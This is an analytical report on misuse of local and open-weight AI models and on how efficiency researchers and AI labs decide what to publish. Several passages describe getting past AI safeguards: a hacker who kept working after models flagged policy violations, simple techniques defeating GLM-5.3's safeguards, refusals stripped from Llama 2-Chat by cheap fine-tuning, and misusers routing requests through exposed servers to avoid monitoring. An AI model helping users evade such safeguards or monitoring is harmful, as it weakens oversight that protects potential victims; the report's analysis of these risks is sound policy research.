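Nobody can count how often people misuse local models. Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from companies that run AI services, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company can see only how people use its own service. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report found that some of the people it banned also used other companies' models, so a provider may see only part of what a misuser does.

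Other sources are less biased but patchy. Police sometimes seize a computer with a model on it, and security companies study malicious software found on victims' machines. But a phishing email or a fake photograph rarely shows which model produced it, and Puri notes that reports of AI-enabled attacks seldom name the model. The shortage of known cases involving local models is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

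Scans of the internet show that running a model privately is common. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers, in 130 countries, that ran Ollama, a popular program for local models, and accepted requests from strangers. Most of the owners had probably misconfigured the program. The scans miss everyone who configured it properly, and they don't show what anyone used a model for. Misusers could also avoid monitoring by sending requests to somebody else's exposed machine.

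### Sexual abuse imagery

The strongest evidence of misuse on local models concerns sexual images made without the subjects' consent, including images of children. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted over 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make images offline without being detected.

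Many of these offenders never moved away from a monitored service, because the main commercial image generators blocked such requests from the start. Local misuse also predates today's AI boom. DeepNude, an app released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes on the user's own computer. It used a variant of pix2pix, an image model small enough for ordinary hardware. According to Puri, people downloaded the app over 95,000 times in its first week, and copies appeared on other sites after the original closed.

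Quantization made little difference here. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model that brought good image generation to home computers in 2022, has about a billion weights, which take up only 2 GB at 16 bits each. Another piece of efficiency research, a method by Rombach and colleagues that Stable Diffusion uses, mattered much more. Earlier diffusion models made a picture by removing noise from all of its pixels over many steps. The new method removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the compressed version has 16,384, or 48 times fewer. The researchers wanted people with limited hardware to be able to generate images, and they succeeded. This is probably the clearest case of published efficiency research contributing to serious harm outside monitored services, though the harm also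 required somebody to release the weights.

Even in this domain, people use hosted services when those services let them. In January 2026 the social network X restricted image generation by its chatbot Grok after users made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people.

The growth of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images, is weaker evidence about AI. Puri writes that the FBI declared a global sextortion crisis "fueled by generative models", but the FBI's February 2023 warning is mainly about criminals who trick children into sending real images, which requires no AI.

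### Fraud and disinformation

Puri's main evidence about fraud and disinformation is a simulation. He based four campaigns on historical cases and split each into pieces of text, images and audio that a model would have to generate or transcribe. He then measured how much work each kind of piece took on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017.

| Campaign | Historical case | What the models had to produce | Time allowed |
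|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Fraud against the company Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, and two images | 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | Automated accounts posting about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Voice cloning | Telephone scams, 2023 | A spoken reply to 2–10 seconds of speech | 1–2 seconds |

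The speed of hardware a campaign needs is

C = (1/T) · (Σ images + Σ text-to-speech + Σ speech-to-text + Σ text)

where each sum adds up the work for every item of that kind and T is the time allowed. Puri calculated this once for arithmetic and once for memory traffic. He repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from ranges like those in the table, and took the middle 95% of the results. Finally, he multiplied the upper bounds by ten, to cover extra work such as researching the victims, and divided the lower bounds by ten in case attackers used more efficient software.

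A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could cover much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s would exceed even the highest estimates, and he put their price on eBay at "mere thousands of dollars".

The simulation shows that these campaigns are feasible on cheap hardware, but not that anyone has run them that way. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts did their damage before good text generators existed, although AI would have saved those criminals labour.

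Saving money is a weak reason to run such a campaign locally. The largest version of the phishing campaign needs 25,000 × 500 = 12.5 million tokens. A gaming card running a 32-billion-weight model at 67 tokens per second could write them in just over two days. At $8 per million tokens, roughly GPT-4.1's price by Puri's figures, an API would charge $100 for the same text. A fraudster who expects to steal millions will not care about $100, so the main attraction of a local model is that nobody can refuse the requests or keep records of them.

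Puri also cites figures meant to show that AI-enabled fraud is rising quickly, and these are weaker than they look:

- **Business email fraud.** He writes that the FBI counted $2.9 billion in losses in 2023 and named generative AI as a key driver. The amount is correct, but the FBI's annual reports give $2.4 billion for 2021, $2.7 billion for 2022 and $2.8 billion for 2024. Losses grew faster before ChatGPT's release, in late 2022, than after it.
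- **Phishing.** The security company SlashNext reported a 1,265% increase in the year after ChatGPT's release. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that AI wrote the emails, and SlashNext sells protection against phishing.
- **Voice scams.** In a McAfee survey, a quarter of adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Only 10% said it had happened to them, yet Puri's appendix describes the fraud as "affecting ~25% of Americans".

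None of these figures separates local models from hosted ones.

Small models can deceive people. Puri cites one experiment in which participants could identify fake faces only about 60% of the time, although the generator had fewer than a billion weights. Another had a similar result for artificial speech from open models, including one with under 10 million weights. In a third, a language model with 7 billion weights was about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. Some fraudsters probably run voice and face generators on their own machines, since the software is free and needs little computing power. But those generators were already small enough to run locally before the recent advances in compression. There is little public evidence about whether fraudsters also generate text locally.

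### Hacking

Hackers have started to write malware that uses language models, but mostly through hosted services. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a program that used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate commands to run on an infected computer. The model is open-weight and would fit on a gaming graphics card, but the attackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face. A hosted copy is more practical because an 18 GB model is hard to smuggle onto a victim's computer, and most victims' computers couldn't run it. In November 2025 Google reported on PromptFlux, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code.

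The best-known example with a local model, PromptLock, was a research prototype rather than an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found this ransomware, which generated its code with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b running through Ollama. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was theirs. Compression mattered in this case because OpenAI distributes gpt-oss-20b in a roughly 4-bit format that runs in 16 GB of memory, whereas its 21 billion weights would take 42 GB at 16 bits.

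Much more capable attackers have used monitored services. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, with the model doing most of the work. These reports have the limitation described above, since Anthropic could not have published a similar one about a local model.

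*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case without that problem. OALABS, a security research group, obtained a hacker's working files from a computer he had taken over to launch attacks. He had broken into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His files could easily have shown that he used a local model, but the work Uren describes relied on those two monitored models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus flagged nine, and he was able to continue each time.

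Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. That may be true, but it would have made little difference to the hacker's victims, because monitoring had not stopped him. Uren thinks monitoring failed because criminal hacking looks the same as authorised security testing unless the provider knows the user's intent.

Monitoring may still deter people who worry about being caught later. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that providers' logs had limited attackers' use of AI because an investigation could expose their methods and targets. In his view, this changed in June 2026, when Z.AI released GLM-5.2, the first open-weight model that many people considered good enough for long, independent hacking tasks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in separate evaluations by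 Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. These results don't show that any attacker ran the model privately.

There are several plausible reasons why more attackers hadn't already switched to local models. The best closed models are better at long tasks, and AISI, the British government's AI security institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tests. Hosted models also need no setup, and the resellers who supply distillers with fraudulent accounts could supply hackers too. A commenter on Saxe's article was surprised that malicious users had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models, and suggested that large models are hard to deploy and that other companies' APIs are risky because they are monitored.

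Saxe expects criminals to run open-weight models on private servers and sell access, much as they already sell malware. If he is right, many misusers could leave monitored services without running a model on their own hardware.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI released the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders five months earlier because of similar abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases the cyber capabilities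 available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can use the model too.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In a harder test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6% and GLM-5.2 on none. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's API prices.

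Other testers agree that the model is strong for an open one, but they put it further behind the leaders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it trailed the best American models by about four months. Vonk reports that CAISI gave it 61.1% on the Chrome test and 9.4% on another exploit test, compared with 100% and 44.4% for the best American model. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, so its percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other openly available model it had tested.

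Anthropic competes with Z.AI and gains commercially if customers see open weights as dangerous. But CAISI and Irregular have no such obvious stake, and their findings support the central claim that the public can now download a model with serious hacking ability.

Whether people can run GLM-5.3 at home depends on how much they compress it. The full model has 753 billion weights and Flash has 321 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The table combines hardware requirements from SGLang's *GLM 5.3*, a guide for server operators, and from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models.

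| Version | Approximate memory or file size | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, 16-bit | 1,500 GB | A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or several smaller servers |
| GLM-5.3, 8-bit | 810 GB | A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips |
| GLM-5.3, "2-bit" | 239 GB | A Mac Studio desktop with 256 GB of memory |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, "1-bit" | 102 GB | A laptop with 128 GB of memory |

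The names of the compressed versions are misleading. A 239 GB file averages about 2.5 bits per weight, and Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists the "1-bit" file at 93 GB, or 2.3 bits per weight. Unsloth says the compressed full model keeps about 81% "top-1 accuracy" and the compressed Flash 71%. This probably measures how often the compressed model's first choice of next token matches the original's. If so, compression changes about 19% of the full model's choices and 29% of Flash's. Many of those changes will be harmless, but building an exploit takes thousands of steps and 2-bit models tend to do much worse at long chains of reasoning, so the published hacking scores probably don't apply to these versions.

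Running GLM-5.3 on a personal machine would therefore require compression, and the machine would still be very expensive. A hacker could more easily rent a server with eight H200s, and the server's owner would normally not see the conversation. The server would run the model with no loss of quality and cost $16 an hour, at the rate of $2 per chip per hour implied by Anthropic's cost estimates in Vonk's article.

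Many people wanted the compressed versions anyway. By 2 September, eight days after the weights came out, noze had counted 74,544 downloads of Unsloth's files for the full model. That count includes hobbyists, companies and repeated downloads, so it is weak evidence of misuse. On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Only six weeks had passed since the release, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran privately. Still, an immediate wave of attacks would probably have left some trace.

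Misusing local models for hacking in general is now technically realistic for a well-equipped attacker, and some such misuse has probably happened. The documented serious attacks, however, relied on monitored services.

### Biology

The known concerns about biology also involve a monitored service. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opens with the disclosure, in September 2026, that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Anthropic could discover this only because the person used its service. The same work on a private model might never have been discovered, so the lack of known local cases is especially hard to interpret.

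It is also uncertain how much a model would help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The AI group was no more likely to complete a core set of tasks related to producing a virus. About four people in that group (5.2%) finished the set, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other.

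With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who may need help with different problems. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but models have improved a great deal since then, so it offers little reassurance about those of late 2026.

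The trial did not test small local models. They would probably have helped less than the leading models of the same period, since they are worse at recalling facts. There is no public case of anyone using one for a biological attack. A small model would also not replace the laboratory, materials and practical skill that such an attack requires.

Some researchers think a serious AI-enabled attack is likely enough to plan for. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

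## What do efficiency researchers publish, and what do they say about misuse?

Efficiency researchers usually publish everything another person would need to use their methods. They post a preprint (a paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed), often with code that anybody can download. Volunteers and companies then build the best methods into free software. When the papers discuss misuse at all, the discussion is usually a sentence or two long.

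### From preprint to free software

*COMPOT* (Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues, 2026) links to its code on the first page, as does Kang and Ryu's paper. Zuo and colleagues promise to release theirs once a conference accepts the paper. Conferences encourage sharing code. NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, requires "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", though not necessarily code, and expects anyone presenting a new algorithm to explain how to reproduce it. Authors who share code should include the exact commands for repeating their results. An author who left out a key step to make misuse harder would probably get worse reviews.

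Efficiency researchers often say they aim to run models on cheap machines. Kang and Ryu's method stores weights in 1.61 bits on average. They give the example of shrinking an old 7-billion-weight Llama from 12.31 GB to 1.56 GB so that it fits on a laptop graphics chip with 2 GB of memory.

Free software can adopt a new method quickly. Dettmers and colleagues posted the QLoRA preprint on 23 May 2023, and Hugging Face announced support for the method in its main software library the next day. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues posted in October 2022, did not reach that library until August 2023, although volunteers had made their own versions for Meta's Llama models that spring.

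DeepSeek Sparse Attention is a more recent example. An ordinary model processes each new token using every earlier one, so the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of its length. DeepSeek's method scores the earlier tokens with a small component that takes little compute, and the model then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. In a conversation of 131,072 tokens, that is one token in 64.

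DeepSeek researchers and academic colleagues posted a preprint about a related method in February 2025. On 29 September, the company published a technical report on the new method, the weights of a model that used it, and code for the fast calculations. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running models on servers, announced support the same day, and DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half. Less than five months later, Z.AI used the method in GLM-5, a forerunner of GLM-5.3. The DeepSeek model had about 671 billion weights, so people with servers benefited first, but anyone can build the method into a smaller model.

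### The GPTQ and QLoRA ethics statements

Frantar and colleagues ended the GPTQ paper with a short ethics statement. They did not expect the technical details to raise significant ethical problems, because the method is general and needs only a little random text. They called for research on whether compression makes models more biased. They acknowledged that GPTQ makes very large models more accessible, "for better or for worse", but named no particular misuse. That was a reasonable amount to say in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, when few people had a capable model to compress.

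In the QLoRA paper, Dettmers and colleagues called fine-tuning a dual-use technology that people can abuse, but defended making it cheaper. They argued that language models were quickly becoming ubiquitous anyway, and that wider access would allow more independent study than leaving the technology to large companies that release neither models nor code. They also expected QLoRA to help small teams compete with those companies and to let people keep their data private.

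Dettmers and colleagues were right about both the benefits of QLoRA and its potential for abuse. Wider access has helped safety research, since much of the work on whether compression weakens refusals comes from people experimenting with small open models on modest hardware. But in October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that they had removed the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat with one GPU and less than $200. They used LoRA, the technique that QLoRA adapts to need less memory. Dettmers and colleagues gave good reasons to expect benefits from wider access, but they did not try to estimate whether the benefits would outweigh the harm.

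### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so. The next year, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist. One question on it was whether the authors had discussed potential negative effects. By 2024 the checklist had 15 questions, rising to 16 in the 2026 version, and authors had to attach their answers to the paper. ICML, another large conference, has required an impact statement since 2024, but its template includes a stock sentence for authors who see nothing worth highlighting.

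Three of the 2026 NeurIPS questions relate to misuse. Authors must say whether their work follows the conference's code of ethics, whether they discuss the work's effects on society, and whether they describe safeguards for releasing risky models or data. They can answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A", with a short reason.

In its guidance on societal effects, NeurIPS tells authors to point out any "direct path" to harmful applications. For instance, someone who improves the quality of generative models might mention deepfakes. But the inventor of a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it "could enable people to train models that generate Deepfakes faster".

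That exemption is sensible up to a point, because readers would learn nothing if everyone with a general method wrote that criminals might use it. But the guidance covers harmful applications, while the main worry about efficiency research is who can run a model and where. A method that lets a capable model fit on a gaming card may increase unmonitored use even if the method has no particular application. The example is also about training, so researchers who make models cheaper to run have to decide for themselves whether it covers them.

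NeurIPS's suggestions for reducing harm include restricting access to models, monitoring for misuse and "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML". The last suggestion makes sense if the harm comes from a few rich companies controlling AI, but it could make misuse worse.

The question about safeguards is narrower. NeurIPS asks what authors have done to release high-risk models or data responsibly, such as setting usage rules, restricting access or adding safety filters. Under its definition, "N/A" means that the paper poses "no such risks", which in context means risks from the models or data it releases. Someone who publishes only a compression method has no model to restrict or filter, so "N/A" is a fair answer, as it was for HCInfer.

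### Five recent answers

In *You Had One Job*, LeVi, Lapid and colleagues (2025) give more bits to the layers of a model that matter most for a chosen task. In *RPFQ-ViT*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compress image classifiers to 2 bits per weight. Both groups answered "N/A" to the question about safeguards, as did the other three in the table. These papers illustrate the kinds of reasons researchers give, but the sample is too small to show how common each reason is.

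| Researchers | What the method does | Reason for "N/A" on safeguards | Harms discussed elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Gives more bits to sensitive parts of the key-value cache | They release no models or data with a risk of misuse | None in the section their checklist cites |
| LeVi and colleagues | Gives more bits to layers that matter for a task | They release only code for compressing existing models | Easier use of capable models for harm |
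| Makhov and colleagues | Replaces each weight matrix with two cheaper ones | They release no new models, and compressed ones inherit the original's safeguards | Misuse, misinformation, bias, privacy leaks |
| Yang and colleagues | Trains a small model to reason in fewer words | Their methods pose no significant risks | Confident errors, inherited bias |
| Fan and colleagues | Compresses image classifiers | They release no high-risk generative models | Surveillance |

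The claim that safeguards carry over is the most doubtful. A compressed model inherits the original's licence, but compression can change how it behaves. When Makhov and colleagues compressed an old 7-billion-weight Llama by 20%, one version of their method lowered its average test score from 65.1 to 59.1. If a model's other answers change that much, we have little reason to assume that its refusals would stay the same. In the paper itself, they recommend that compressed models have the same safeguards and evaluations as the originals, which is good advice for companies, but misusers will ignore it.

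In their checklist, Zuo and colleagues answered "Yes" to the question about societal effects and cited a section that supposedly acknowledges that efficiency could make misuse easier. That section covers only test coverage, calibration, design choices and possible extensions. Perhaps they cut the acknowledgement while editing. In their answer about ethics, they ruled out "dual-use concerns beyond general LLM deployment efficiency". They in effect concede that efficiency is itself a dual-use concern, but they do not discuss it.

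Yang and colleagues are probably right that their method poses little risk, because it needs the larger model's full probabilities and so would rarely work through a commercial API. Their argument would be much less convincing for distillation in general, because many companies accuse others of using it to copy closed models.

Surveillance is the most specific harm in the table. Fan and colleagues made image classifiers 5.4 to 7.1 times smaller and 1.4 to 1.6 times faster on ordinary phones. Their method is meant for efficient image recognition on small devices, which somebody building a surveillance system might also want.

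LeVi and colleagues warn in general terms that more efficient deployment can lower barriers to harmful use, and they recommend safety tests before anyone deploys a compressed model. Their method measures which layers respond most to a set of sample prompts and protects those layers during compression. On a test of code understanding, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored 50.3% at 16 bits and took up 5.75 GB. GPTQ shrank it to 1.93 GB but cut the score to 24.7%, while one version of their method shrank it to 2.25 GB and scored 46.8%. LeVi and colleagues do not discuss the more specific concern that a misuser could try the method with prompts about hacking, to preserve that skill while compressing everything else.

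The paper's results suggest that a misuser would gain very little by calibrating a compressed model for one task. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model calibrated with a mixture of trivia, code and reasoning prompts did better on all three tests than versions calibrated for each test separately. On code, it scored 49.6%, compared with 47.2% for the code-specific version. Across several models, 87.5% of the decisions about which layers to protect were the same whatever the task. An ordinary compressed model would therefore probably work about as well for a hacker as a specialised one. Readers would have learned more about the method's risks from two sentences making this point than from a general warning about lower barriers.

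### Arguments for and against openness

The main argument for publishing freely is that each paper's contribution to harm is remote and small. A compression researcher supplies only the first of the five links in the dual-use argument, and any harm depends on what other people do afterwards.

Most papers also improve only slightly on methods that are already public. A fraudster would not notice Zuo and colleagues' improvement over an ordinary 4-bit cache, for example. The savings in money and energy are small too, but they are much more certain than any benefit to a fraudster, and many ordinary users share them.

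Openness also helps other researchers catch mistakes. One of Fan and colleagues' 2-bit classifiers scored 79.33% on ImageNet, while the uncompressed version scored 77.89% after the same amount of training. Compression usually lowers accuracy, so the result could reflect a useful side effect of their training method or a problem with the comparison. Other people can investigate if they have the code, but sometimes even that is not enough. Yang and colleagues could not run a rival method's original code and had to write their own version.

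The strongest argument on the other side is that small improvements add up. If 14 papers each cut the memory a model needs by 5%, together they would roughly halve it (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49), although each group could truthfully call its contribution minor. Real improvements overlap and rarely multiply this way, but researchers often design them to work together. Makhov and colleagues report that applying 4-bit GPTQ after their own method gives better results than quantization alone at the same size. Zuo and colleagues present their method as a layer that people can add to any future cache quantization method.

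Nobody is responsible for assessing the total effect. Conference reviewers judge one paper at a time. Researchers who publish a method can fairly say that they release no model. Developers who release a model can test whether its safeguards survive current compression methods, but not future ones. The volunteers who post compressed copies do not have to fill in a checklist.

A single research group cannot predict how its method will combine with everyone else's, so longer impact statements would not solve this problem. An outside body would help more by regularly measuring which models fit on ordinary hardware and how well they perform dangerous tasks. Epoch AI's 2025 comparison of models for gaming cards did part of this, but it measured only general ability.

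### Results that companies keep back

Companies do not publish all of their efficiency research. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the API price of its o3 model by 80%, saying only that it had improved the software that serves the model. Two months later, Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 33 times less energy than a year earlier. It named some of the techniques, including quantization and distillation, but did not publish the details of its system.

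Companies have published other efficiency work too. DeepSeek released several parts of the software behind its service over five days in February 2025. That April, Google researchers posted TurboQuant, a method for quantizing the key-value cache, and about a year later Zuo and colleagues built on it and two other methods.

The most likely reason for the secrecy is competition, as with much of these companies' capability research. A company that can serve a model for half of what its rivals pay has little reason to explain how. While the method stays secret, it is used only on the company's own monitored servers. Commercial secrecy therefore keeps some efficiency results from people who run models at home, even if nobody intended it to prevent misuse.

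## How do AI laboratories decide what capability research to publish?

Capability research aims to make AI models better at what they do. The leading laboratories published most of theirs until a few years ago and now publish much less. They usually explain that rivals would benefit and that somebody might misuse the results. Both reasons favour secrecy, so a company's explanation rarely shows which one mattered more. The company's later releases, and who received them, are better evidence.

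### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a paper describing the model's design and released the weights of the smallest of four versions. It withheld the other weights, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It then released the larger versions in stages.

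| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Concerns about malicious use |
| May | 355 million | It was sharing larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |

OpenAI also used the nine months to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 of the next largest. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the model was harmless, since few people had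 the full version and machine-written spam is hard to trace.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention, and outsiders could not check its claims without the model. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine *The Gradient* that releasing it would help people learn to distrust fake text, as they had with edited photographs. The most practical objection was that others could rebuild it. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did so by adapting public code, at an estimated cloud computing cost of $50,000. They released their 1.5-billion-weight copy in August, so the public waited about six months for such a model instead of nine.

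Safety was probably OpenAI's main reason for delaying the full release of GPT-2. OpenAI had no product based on the model to protect, and a company guarding a commercial asset would not have given it away in November. The publicity may have helped OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement, but it could have had that publicity without withholding anything.

### Six recommendations

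The debate over GPT-2 left researchers without agreed rules for the next case. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and advocacy organizations, published six recommendations for three groups.

| Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Disclose additional information in their papers; make it normal to discuss the consequences of research |
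| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project; commend researchers who identify harmful ones |
| Conferences and journals | Make engagement with consequences part of peer review; set up a separate review process for risky papers |

These recommendations are mostly about noticing risks and don't specify which results are too dangerous to publish. The Partnership on AI thought publishing as openly as possible was probably right in most cases. For the exceptions, it described several options besides permanent secrecy. Researchers could delay a paper until defences were ready, announce a release date in advance, wait until another group was close to publishing similar work, or share the work only with people who asked for access.

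The organisation foresaw several ways one group's caution could fail. A competitor might launch a similar system while the careful group waited, or a conference might reject a paper because its authors had withheld their data. It also warned that a company might use responsible publication as an excuse to protect its intellectual property. The recommendations were voluntary. Conferences now ask about societal effects in their checklists, but nobody can make a company submit a paper.

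### From withheld weights to withheld methods

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, its 2020 successor to GPT-2, through an API and never released the weights. But it published the model's size, its design and a description of its training data. Readers could estimate the training computation as 6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.2 × 10^23 operations.

That became impossible with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's technical report omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The report did describe how OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss before training finished, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

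L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation a developer used. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. But OpenAI drew the graph with GPT-4's computation set to 1, so competitors learned that the prediction worked but not how large the training run was.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was at the time a more important reason for OpenAI's secrecy than safety, though he expected that to change. This is unusually direct evidence about motives, given that emphasising safety would have made him look better.

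Pilz and colleagues thought that both concerns were making leading developers reluctant to publish algorithmic advances. They observed that these advances were spreading mainly when employees changed companies, and otherwise through leaks or independent discovery. Their model assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms. Secrecy breaks that assumption, because the company that finds an improvement gets the performance effect while the access effect is delayed.

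Even a short delay in publication can be valuable. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a company that missed a year of progress would need about 2.5 times as much computation as its rivals to get the same result (2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5). Language models may improve at a different rate, and no company would miss all of its rivals' progress.

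Training methods still spread through publication, though more from developers that release their model weights than from closed ones. In December 2024, for example, DeepSeek published a long technical report that explained in detail how to train a strong model, V3, cheaply. It covered the model's design, its use of 8-bit numbers in training and the 2.8 million GPU-hours the training took.

### Delays at Google DeepMind

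In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI then used it to build the GPT models. In 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products.

The *Financial Times* described a stricter system in April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One of the scientists interviewed said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

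The reported reasons were mainly commercial. The rule apparently depended on whether a competitor would want a result, whereas a safety rule would depend on what somebody could do with it. The *Financial Times* also reported that the company had a separate policy for security flaws, under which researchers give the affected company a chance to fix the problem before they publish. That delay helps prevent people from exploiting the flaw, and it can end once the affected company has had time to fix it.

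The best open-weight models trail closed ones by three to five months on most public measures, so a method published after a six-month delay could already be out of date at the leading companies.

### What Anthropic withheld and published in late 2026

A company's methods can also be evidence of how quickly AI is advancing. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The data covered training computation, unreleased models' test scores and forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

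Readers cannot fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz still preferred a redacted report to none, but he especially regretted losing the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue.

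Anthropic's reason for secrecy is hard to classify. It has called on companies to slow the development of the most capable models, and giving everyone a faster way to train them would work against that, but secrecy also protects its lead. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the material to a British parliamentary committee in a letter on 4 December, saying that it was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

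The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have grounds not to publish the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said that White's reasoning added to concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety. A parliamentary committee does not train models, so neither of Anthropic's reasons applies to the committee itself. The remaining worry is a leak, which a supervised reading could make less likely.

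Companies have been more willing to publish measurements than methods. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining results going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its success by the average loss per token, L, which is lower when the model gives the real next token a higher probability. Perplexity, e^L, expresses the same uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens to choose from. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

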